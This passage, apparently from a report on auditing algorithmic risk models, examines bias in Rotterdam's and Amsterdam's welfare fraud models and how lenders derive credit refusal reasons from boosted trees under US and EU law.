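For parents, most of the gap comes from other columns that tend to go with having children, such as having been in a relationship. The two figures are not quite comparable, since one covers all parents and the other covers parents of a single child, but this mismatch is too small to explain the difference between them. A lender or city that published only the 1.09 could claim that parenthood hardly matters, even though parents would still be investigated far out of proportion to their numbers. Dutch equal treatment law prohibits both direct and indirect discrimination on the grounds it covers, so neither test is enough alone.

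Gender shows the opposite pattern. The gap in average scores doubles when only gender changes, so other differences between men and women must partly offset the model's penalty for being a woman. One possibility the auditors mention is that women speak better Dutch. In synthetic rows that the auditors generated as a check, men were slightly more likely than women to be in the high-risk group, but changing only gender from male to female still raised scores. An auditor who only compared groups in those rows would have concluded that the model favoured women.

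The city investigated only people at the top of the ranking, so a small shift in scores can move many people from just below the cut-off to just above it. An average difference of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 can therefore go with a difference of 25 per cent in the chance of being in the high-risk group.

Several columns recorded Dutch proficiency, so the auditors changed them all together. When they set everyone's Dutch to poor, 2.22 times as many people exceeded the threshold as when they set it to good. The Netherlands Institute of Human Rights considers selecting people by language to be indirect discrimination based on origin, so these variables worried the auditors most.

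The auditors also changed several characteristics at once. When they gave everyone the profile of a financially struggling single mother, almost three times as many people scored above the threshold as when they gave everyone the profile of a man with the opposite characteristics. A migrant mother profile put more than 26 per cent of the copied rows above the threshold, more than five times the share for its opposite, a single Dutch man. The auditors built the profiles from characteristics they already knew raised the score, so these ratios show how strongly the model's effects can accumulate rather than typical differences between residents.

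### People who do not exist

Like shuffling a column, copying rows can produce people who do not exist, such as people over 60 with a small child.

The auditors dealt with the most obvious contradictions by changing dependent variables together. They found more than 130 dependencies by reading the city's code and data. For example, if one column records someone as a parent, another must record at least one child, so the auditors changed both. The city had also split the district of residence into nine yes-or-no columns, and the auditors changed all nine at once so that nobody lived in two districts. For variables with thousands of values, such as the number of days at the current address, they made copies for a few values, including 0, 10, 100 and 1,000. They avoided ranges because people in the same range would get different scores if it contained one of the trees' cut-offs.

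These rules exclude impossible rows but not improbable ones. A 63-year-old with a toddler breaks no rule, and neither does a recent arrival with eight years of Dutch schooling unless someone has written a rule against it. The group comparisons avoid this problem because they use only real people, which is a good reason to report both tests. The synthetic rows were used to check a separate concern, that the model might behave unusually on its training rows. They mostly gave similar results, except that the group comparison for gender was reversed.

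### Fifty-two young people

Age ranked far ahead of every other variable in the city's importance list. The auditors used the model file to find the direction of its effect. They made copies of the data, giving everyone the same age within each copy and changing that age by ten years between copies. The average score was higher at each younger age, rising from 0.45 at the oldest to 0.559 at the youngest.

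The auditors found that this effect was based on little training data. Only 52 of the roughly 12,700 rows described people under 27. This group made up about 7 per cent of the city's welfare recipients, so a representative data set of that size would have contained about 880 of them.

The data include only 52 young people, so a share of 50 per cent among them has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points in either direction. The model also divided them by gender, district and other variables, so some of its leaves probably reflect only a handful of cases. An auditor can set the age of all 12,700 people to 22 and get a very precise average prediction, but that precision applies only to the model's behaviour. How the model treats a 22-year-old still depends on the 52 young people and on slightly older people who share their leaves.

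### What the city and its court of audit knew

The city's court of audit, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had criticised the model in its 2021 report *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"). It warned that low literacy could act as a proxy and lead to biased outcomes, and that the city had taken too few precautions. Nobody could trace the ethical choices behind the model, and residents could not find out what part it played in their invitation to an interview. The city also did not check whether its algorithms worked better than older methods. An auditor can suspect a proxy from a list of variables, as the court did, but needs the model and some rows of data to measure the effect.

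The city's executive accepted all six of the court's recommendations. In an answer published in the government's Officiële bekendmakingen (official notices), a minister later told the Dutch parliament that the city said it did examine variables for discrimination, but that its records of these checks needed improvement. The court's follow-up report was much milder, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI*.

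Rotterdam's code contained a test for over-representation by gender, age, district and relationship status. The city confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had not used this test. It also said that similar internal assessments had revealed bias. According to the city, it changed the selection of variables four times and suspended the model when it could not remove the bias. It agreed with the journalists' overall findings and concluded that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background.

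After the audit, the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit convened a commission to advise on such models. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) reports the commission's conclusion that cities may use algorithms to select welfare recipients for review only under strict conditions, and that boosted trees are too complex to explain to the people they select. The commission thought that the city could offer only an explanation of the form "X of the N trees selected you because of your age". Boosted trees do not vote, so this describes them poorly, and Shapley values or a sufficient reason would be more informative. But the commission's main point is reasonable, because an exact explanation of a model with 315 variables may be long, and a resident who wants to appeal needs one short enough to dispute. The commission recommended profiles that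 a city can state in one sentence, such as an age range and a type of household.

### A readable model in Amsterdam

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems when it designed Smart Check, a model that screened new welfare applications and suggested which ones to investigate. Lighthouse Reports audited this model too, with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, whose curves an auditor can read directly, and it had only 15 features. MIT Technology Review's article, *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025, republished by the Pulitzer Center), lists some of them, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which could reveal ethnic background. It had dropped age and other variables after criticism from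 a council of benefit recipients and advocates, which still opposed the whole project.

Before the city used the model on live applications, readers could see which facts raised a score and calculate an invented applicant's score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. The city promised in its national register entry, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, that staff would see which data had led to the label. It also stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing procedure on almost all sensitive characteristics.

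The curves could not support that claim about equality. Smart Check had no column for nationality, so the city could find a difference between nationalities only by comparing outcomes, as with age in the lender's forest. To do that, it needed to know each applicant's nationality and whether the model had been right about them.

Amsterdam ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and its investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The first model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also examined its caseworkers' decisions, which is rare, and found that they wrongly investigated women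 more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals.

### Four ways to count wrongful suspicion

Lighthouse Reports could not obtain the rows, because data protection law prevented the city from releasing them. Instead, the city ran the journalists' calculations itself and returned counts of right and wrong flags for eight groups, such as people under 30, Dutch citizens and full-time parents. From these counts, the journalists could calculate the error rates that were out of reach in Rotterdam. For the city's first model they found:

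| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everybody flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model looks worse for non-Dutch applicants on three measures and worse for Dutch applicants on the share of flags that were wrong. This is because a larger share of non-Dutch applications were labelled as worth investigating. The figures imply about 60 per cent, against 47 per cent for Dutch applications.

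The city chose to equalise wrongful flags as a share of all applicants, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. But only 40 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants were not worth investigating, compared with 53 of every 100 Dutch applicants. If the model wrongly flagged 15 of every 100 applicants in each group, the risk for someone who had done nothing wrong would be 37 per cent among non-Dutch applicants and 28 per cent among Dutch applicants.

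Lighthouse Reports overstates the trade-off when it says that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. If groups differ in the true share of cases, an imperfect model cannot equalise the share of flags that are wrong, blameless people's risk of being flagged and the share of real cases found all at once. But a more accurate model could narrow several of these gaps together. The true shares are also uncertain here because they depend on investigators' judgements, and the city acknowledged that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

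Working from counts limited the audit in other ways. The city couldn't reproduce its own division into training and test data, and some results differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain. The counts also covered only one characteristic at a time, so the journalists couldn't check how the model treated women with a migration background. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that bias could remain in such combinations.

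Row-level data can also be unreliable if the owner has altered them. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other health insurance coverage. They gave the auditor aggregate statistics, individual rows with the model's outputs, or individual rows without them. Reducing or anonymising the individual data could greatly increase the auditor's errors, even in simple comparisons between groups.

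### Correction and pilot

To correct the bias, the city reweighted its training cases. Among applications worth investigating, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western nationality. It did the opposite for the other applications. In the reweighted data, non-Western nationality is a weaker sign of a problem, so features that are merely correlated with it become less useful to the algorithm.

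On the earlier applications, the correction worked by the city's measure, giving Western and non-Western applicants almost the same share of wrongful flags. In internal tests, the model also identified applications worth investigating 20 per cent more accurately than caseworkers. But the gap between these groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants also widened, and the city had not tested for bias related to parenthood.

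In 2023 Amsterdam ran a pilot of about three months on nearly 1,600 live applications. The model was meant to lead to fewer investigations with more findings, but it flagged more applications than before and was about as good as caseworkers at finding the right ones. The bias had also changed direction. The model was now 22 per cent more likely to flag women wrongly than men, and more likely to flag Dutch applicants wrongly than non-Dutch ones. In November 2023 the alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the experiment, which had cost an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The city went back to its caseworkers, whose biases it had measured but not corrected.

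Neither account explains why the bias reversed, and some of the change may be due to chance. If the model wrongly flagged a tenth of the 1,600 applicants, and equal numbers of men and women applied, a gap of 22 per cent would mean that it wrongly flagged about 88 women and 72 men. Even if its true error rates for men and women were the same, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. A sample of this size is therefore weak evidence that the model had become biased against women, though the pilot did not show that the model was fair either.

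### Faults outside the trees

The rise in investigations has a simpler explanation. The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations, and more than half of these applications had turned out to be worth investigating. Among all applications, caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent. A model that learns from a pool with so many positive cases gives scores that are too high for ordinary applicants. If $\pi$ is the share of positive cases in training and $\pi'$ the share in use, one can correct a score $p$ to $p'$ with the formula

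$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

provided that the positive cases, and the negative ones, look alike in both populations. With shares of 50 and 7 per cent, an applicant exactly at the threshold of 0.56 has a corrected probability of only about 9 per cent. The city would have had to set the threshold at about 0.93 to flag only people whose chance of being worth an investigation exceeded one half. Nobody could have discovered this from the curves, which would look the same whichever population the city applied them to.

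Rotterdam's training data had a similar fault. About half of the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with 21 per cent in a random sample of recipients, so scores tend to be lower in the real population than in the training data. When the auditors replaced their threshold with one estimated for the real population, the share of the migrant mother copy that scored above it rose from 26 to nearly 50 per cent.

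How a city chooses whom to investigate can also create a pattern in the data that does not exist among recipients in general. Rotterdam's cases came partly from random samples and partly from anonymous tips and investigations of particular groups. Suppose 21 per cent of both younger and older recipients break a rule, but the city investigates older people at random and younger ones only after a tip, and 60 per cent of tips are correct. The records will show violations by 60 per cent of the younger people investigated and 21 per cent of the older ones. The trees will learn that youth is a warning sign, and importance scores, curves and Shapley values will correctly show that the model treats it as one. El Aazani and colleagues consider age an acceptable criterion in principle, but its effect can still be unreliable when the model has learned it from 52 people.

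To prevent such loops, the commission recommends that cities keep investigating random samples alongside any model. These samples would also provide the labels that auditors need. Even if Rotterdam had released its labels, they would have covered only people it had investigated, and the journalists did not know which of these people it had selected at random.

Rotterdam's labels did not distinguish deliberate from accidental violations, so its "fraud" model could learn to recognise people who have trouble with forms. This would help explain why poor Dutch language skills raised the scores. The commission accepts that low literacy may indicate a risk of mistakes. It is more open to using the variable to offer help but rejects it for strict checks, even though the trees could be identical in both cases.

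Some columns had no clear meaning. Rotterdam stored each recipient's language as a code, and many people had the code 0, which the city said it did not understand. People with this code were over-represented in the high-risk group. For caseworkers' notes, the data recorded only whether a note existed. People with poor Dutch were less likely to have comments in fields such as "attitude", and this absence slightly raised the score of the auditors' migrant worker profile. A rule such as "the language code is 0 and there is no comment on attitude" could exactly explain part of someone's score, but nobody could tell that person what the rule meant.

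Audits of deployed public systems remain rare, and two recent ones concern models that don't use trees. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) examines a formula for selecting students whose grants might be incorrect. The formula adds a factor for distance from the parents' home to a factor for age, and multiplies the sum by a factor for the type of education, which is 1.2 for the lowest vocational levels and 1.0 for higher professional education. Anyone can calculate a student's score by hand, but an auditor still needs data about the students to find out whether those with high scores disproportionately have a migration background.

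*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited a public employment agency in Barcelona using about 497,000 records of candidates and vacancies. The vendor of the agency's job-matching platform kept its ranking method secret. Men and women had nearly the same overall outcomes. But for jobs with middling salaries, the agency shortlisted women at 79 per cent of the rate for men, and candidates aged 55 and over were missing entirely, although they make up 15.6 per cent of the city's labour force. The records left out people whom the platform's search had filtered out, so the audit could not establish whether the platform, the agency's staff or the pool of applicants was responsible.

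## From feature scores to the reasons given for a credit refusal

Rotterdam's welfare recipients could not find out what part the model had played in their selection, but people refused credit in the United States have a right to know why. Since 1976, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) has required lenders to give these applicants the specific principal reasons for the refusal or explain how to request them. Lenders usually choose the reasons from a list of standard phrases known as reason codes, such as "length of credit history".

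To turn a score into these phrases, a lender that uses boosted trees chooses reference applicants, computes each feature's contribution to the score, groups the features into reason codes and reports the top few. The choice made at each step can change the reasons in the letter.

### From a score to a letter

The lender and all the figures in this example are fictitious. The lender's boosted model has four trees with one question each. The model adds up their outputs in points of risk and approves anyone with 100 points or fewer. Carla has a short credit history, a late payment in the past year, and a $4,800 balance on a credit card with a $5,000 limit. She gets 140 points.

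The lender compares her with all applicants and, separately, with those it only just approves, who have 90 or 100 points. Of every 100 applicants it only just approves, 40 have a short history and a heavily used card with a high balance, 35 have a short history and a late payment, and 25 have a late payment and a heavily used card with a high balance.

| Feature | Points | Just approved: share with it | Carla's excess | All applicants: share with it | Carla's excess |
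|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History under three years | 50 | 75% | 12.5 | 20% | 40 |
| Late payment in past year | 40 | 60% | 16 | 20% | 32 |
| Card use above 80% of limit | 30 | 65% | 10.5 | 30% | 21 |
| Card balance above $4,000 | 20 | 65% | 7 | 40% | 12 |
| Total | 140 | | 46 | | 105 |

Each tree uses only one feature, so Carla's excess for a feature is its points multiplied by the share of the group without that feature. Interventional Shapley values give the same numbers.

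**Reference applicants.** Carla's main problem is her late payment when she is compared with applicants who only just passed, and her short history when she is compared with all applicants. Her short history counts for less in the first comparison because three quarters of that group have one too. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) names both comparisons as acceptable methods in its official comments on Regulation B, which implements ECOA (*Comment for 1002.9*).

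The main reason for a low score can also depend on which successful applicants are used for comparison. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated an applicant with a recent serious delinquency (a missed payment) who was using 53 per cent of the available credit. When they compared the applicant with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, delinquency contributed most to the gap in scores. When they compared the same applicant, under the same model, with those who had more similar payment histories and used 27 per cent of their credit on average, revolving credit (card debt and similar borrowing) contributed most.

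A lender can compare Carla with the average of a group or with a single record. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) uses Baseline Shapley, which takes one reference record and fills in its values for the features treated as unknown. If that record belongs to a just-approved applicant with a short history and a heavily used card, the late payment accounts for the whole 40-point gap. If it belongs to one with a short history and a late payment, the 50-point gap comes from card use (30) and balance (20), and none of it from the late payment. Averaging over the group avoids an arbitrary choice between the two records, but the result doesn't compare Carla with any actual person.

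Card use and card balance largely record the same thing. If the lender reports them separately, the late payment is the top reason code with 16 points, but if it combines them under "amount owed on credit cards", that becomes the top code with 17.5. Sudjianto and Burakov argue for treating balance, limit and use as one block, because use is balance divided by limit and changing one alone would create an impossible record. This is a good argument for grouping these three features, but it doesn't settle how to treat features that are merely related, such as late card payments and late mortgage payments.

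The lender could also attribute the decision, rather than the score, to Carla's features. In 40 of the 100 comparisons with just-approved applicants, the late payment alone keeps her from approval. Card debt does so in 35 and her short history in 25. The late payment therefore ranks first again, even with the card features combined.

**The top few.** Suppose that the lender's letters give two reasons. Carla could receive any of these four:

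| Compared with | Card features | First reason | Second reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just approved | separate | late payment | short history |
| Just approved | combined | card debt | late payment |
| All applicants | separate | short history | late payment |
| All applicants | combined | short history | card debt |

This lender could avoid most of the problem by listing all three codes, but a lender whose model has hundreds of features could not list them all. In its comments, the CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons and advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant, but it also forbids leaving out any factor that was a principal reason. It doesn't define how large a factor's share must be to count as a principal reason.

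The letter may also give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that it was too short. This is usually clear enough for a traditional scorecard, where more of a feature is either always better or always worse. In a boosted model, the same feature can help some applicants and harm others. Sudjianto and Burakov built such an effect into their simulation, where an older credit file helped or hurt applicants depending on how much credit they were using. An applicant told only "age of credit file" could not tell whether theirs was too short.

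### Explaining the score and reversing the refusal

Carla needs to lose 40 points. If she repays $800, her balance falls to $4,000 and her card use to 80 per cent. Neither is then above its threshold, so she gets 90 points and the lender approves her. Raising her credit limit to $6,000 would also bring her card use to 80 per cent, but her balance would still count against her, and the lender would refuse her again at 110 points. Waiting would also work, either until the late payment stops counting, which will happen within a year, or until her credit history is long enough.

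Two of the four possible letters don't mention her card, although repaying $800 is the quickest thing she can do. They still accurately explain why her score differs from other people's. A letter that said only "repay $800" would omit the 40 points she lost for the late payment. If the late payment were a mistake in her credit file, she would need to know about it to have it corrected. Methods that find the easiest change can produce the advice, but they do not replace the list of reasons.

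Neither answer shows a credit analyst how much the card reveals about Carla's risk of default. Sudjianto and Burakov propose a separate measure for this. If 10 per cent of people who match Carla's record in everything but the card details default, and 20 per cent of those who also share the card details do, the odds of default rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25. The measure is the natural logarithm of this factor, 0.81. Like conditional importance, it is zero for each of two columns that record the same delinquency, so a lender that used it to choose reasons could leave the delinquency out of the letter. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore stress that their measure is not a reason for refusal.

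### Testing the tools

The most extensive independent test of explanation tools in lending comes from FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, and Stanford University. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) updates work first published in April 2022. Seven companies applied their commercial tools to the same credit models, and the researchers added several open-source tools. The models included a logistic regression and a small neural network, as well as an XGBoost model and a large neural network that used hundreds of features from credit reports. The data came from a representative sample of American consumers between 2009 and 2017.

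Nobody knew the true reasons for each refusal, so the researchers compared the tools with simple benchmarks. They checked whether applicants who resembled a refused person on the features a tool named were also likely to be refused. They also changed those features in the applicant's favour and measured whether the predicted risk of default fell more than when they changed randomly chosen features, or features closely correlated with the named ones. Some tools passed these tests reliably, while others did no better than the random features. The gap between the best and worst tools was wider for the complex models.

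The tools that did well on these tests also tended to agree with one another. They disagreed more about complex models, mainly because one tool might name mortgage payments 30 days late while another might name payments 60 days late. Combining such features into families removed most of these disagreements.

Grouping features into families increases agreement between tools, partly because it makes chance matches more likely. Two tools that each pick four of 40 features at random will share 0.4 on average. If those features form eight families and each tool picks four families at random, they will share two on average. Higher agreement on families is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, but it still matters for refusal letters, which give applicants the family rather than the individual feature.

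The study did not produce refusal letters. The researchers could not translate the tools' results into reason codes because the credit bureau that supplied the data had required them to mask the descriptions of some features. The models had also been tested and revised much less than those in commercial use. Blattner and Spiess conclude that some tools can provide the first thing a compliant notice needs, and that no tool was best at every task.

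More recent studies address some of what the first test left out. Sudjianto and Burakov use simulated credit records, so they can calculate the true evidence and measure the errors. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) studies a model of credit card default and warns that reasons which change whenever a lender recalibrates its model can create compliance risks. In Carla's case, a small change could reorder her reasons. If retraining raised the points for a late payment from 40 to 44, its excess would be 17.6, just above card debt at 17.5. To check for such changes, an auditor can refit the model on resampled data, as with surrogate trees, and count how many refused applicants get a different first reason.

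### What American law requires

Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, so it isn't enough to write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the CFPB's comments, the reasons must also "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) connects this requirement with the law's aim of preventing discrimination. If reasons did not have to be faithful to the model, a lender could give a harmless-sounding reason when the real one was a protected characteristic.

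The reasons for a refusal must come from the part of the process that the applicant failed. If Carla passed the model and a loan officer then refused her, the letter would have to give the officer's reasons, and attributions of her score would be irrelevant. If a fixed rule rejects everyone with a recent bankruptcy, the lender must give the bankruptcy as the reason.

In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew the best-known official statement on complex models, its circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). The circular stated that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this prevents them from giving accurate reasons. A footnote added that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate them. The CFPB also withdrew *Adverse Action Notification Requirements and Proper Use of Sample Forms* (2023), a circular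 on using the regulation's sample forms with complex models, along with dozens of other documents. Its Federal Register notice (2025) gave general grounds, such as reducing the burden of compliance, and described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) reports that the Bureau issued Circular 2026-03 on 5 May 2026, with much the same message as the 2022 circular. The CFPB's *Recent updates* and newsroom announcements do not mention it. They may not list circulars, but the similar number and content also suggest a possible confusion with Circular 2022-03. Lenders should not rely on Liput's report without seeing the document.

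The duty to give reasons comes from the statute and the regulation and doesn't depend on any circular. The CFPB's July examination manual, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026), still lists it. Lenders can face punitive damages of up to $10,000 in an individual lawsuit. They are not liable for inadvertent mechanical, electronic or clerical errors if they had reasonable procedures to avoid them. Loading the wrong file of reference applicants might qualify, but deliberately choosing an unsuitable reference group probably would not.

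A Shapley ranking fits these rules best, because both of the methods in the CFPB's comments compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average. Those methods suit scorecards, in which each factor has its own points. When trees combine several features, the factors have no separate scores, and Shapley values are one way to construct them. Other methods are acceptable if their results are "substantially similar" to those of either method. It is unclear how close the results must be, since the two methods can rank different reasons first, as they do for Carla. However, conditional Shapley values can be nonzero for a column that the model never uses, so a letter based on them could break the rule that reasons relate only to the factors scored.

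A surrogate is riskier because it may also name features the model doesn't use, and its reasons will be wrong for some applicants. A counterfactual names features the model uses, but it can omit a principal reason, so it probably cannot stand alone. Nothing in the comments prevents a lender from adding a counterfactual to the letter, and the educational purpose of the notices, which the 2022 circular traced back to Congress, is a good argument for doing so.

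An accurate reason can still hide a proxy. A letter that cited short job tenure would be accurate for the forest that favoured older applicants through tenure, but nobody could tell from it that age was involved. American credit law now offers less protection against this. According to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, a rule in force since 21 July 2026 removed the "effects test", under which a practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results. According to the examination manual, a statistically sound scoring system may also use age directly, as long as it doesn't count an elderly applicant's age against them.

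Other laws require different information. When a lender uses a credit score from a credit bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to disclose up to four key factors behind that score, or five if the number of recent credit enquiries is one of them. The lender must still give its own reasons for the refusal. Colorado's amended AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), it will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them and give them a way to correct errors. A ranking of the top four features would not meet that requirement, but a complete list of several hundred values would not tell Carla which of them mattered.

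### Guidance on model risk

Banking supervisors want explanations for a separate reason, to check whether a bank understands its own model. From 2011, the main American guidance on this was the letter SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced it in April. Two other bank regulators issued the same guidance, which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models, so it applies to tree ensembles.

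SR 26-2 has little on explaining models. It treats complexity as a source of risk and asks for review by independent experts with enough standing to get a model changed. It suggests that interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may sometimes be a more practical way to judge whether a model is conceptually sound than examining the theory behind it. It doesn't define interpretability measures, so importance rankings, effect curves, surrogates and Shapley values could all qualify. Counterfactuals for individual customers are less useful for judging soundness, although a large set of them could expose absurd behaviour, such as approvals that depend on a few dollars.

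None of this guidance is enforceable, so banks will not face supervisory criticism merely for ignoring it, though regulators can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, which regulates national banks, also rescinded 1997 guidance on credit scoring models. Blattner and Spiess had cited that document to support the practice of requiring every relationship in a credit model to have an intuitive and defensible link to default. The regulators plan to seek public comment on banks' use of AI, so their position may change again.

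### European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Providing a formula or algorithm, or describing every computing step in detail, would not be enough.

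The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data about them would have changed the result. This comes close to a counterfactual, and a letter telling Carla the effect of repaying $800 would fit it better than a ranking of her features. But the Court did not prescribe a format, so it remains open whether one such change is enough, and whether Shapley values would be acceptable if the lender explained the comparison behind them. A surrogate is again the weakest candidate, since it describes a procedure the lender did not apply. Companies that invoke trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests.

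Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people affected by decisions based on high-risk systems, which generally include credit scoring of individuals. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of that decision. Unlike the data protection rule, this right applies even when the decision is not fully automated, so it can cover the many lenders whose staff make the final choice. "Main elements" could mean a Shapley ranking, a sufficient reason or the loan officer's own grounds, and the Act does not specify which.

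As adopted in 2024, the Act made Article 86 applicable from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main obligations for high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, to December 2027 at the latest. Whether the Article 86 right already applies to a particular refusal therefore depends on the amended text.
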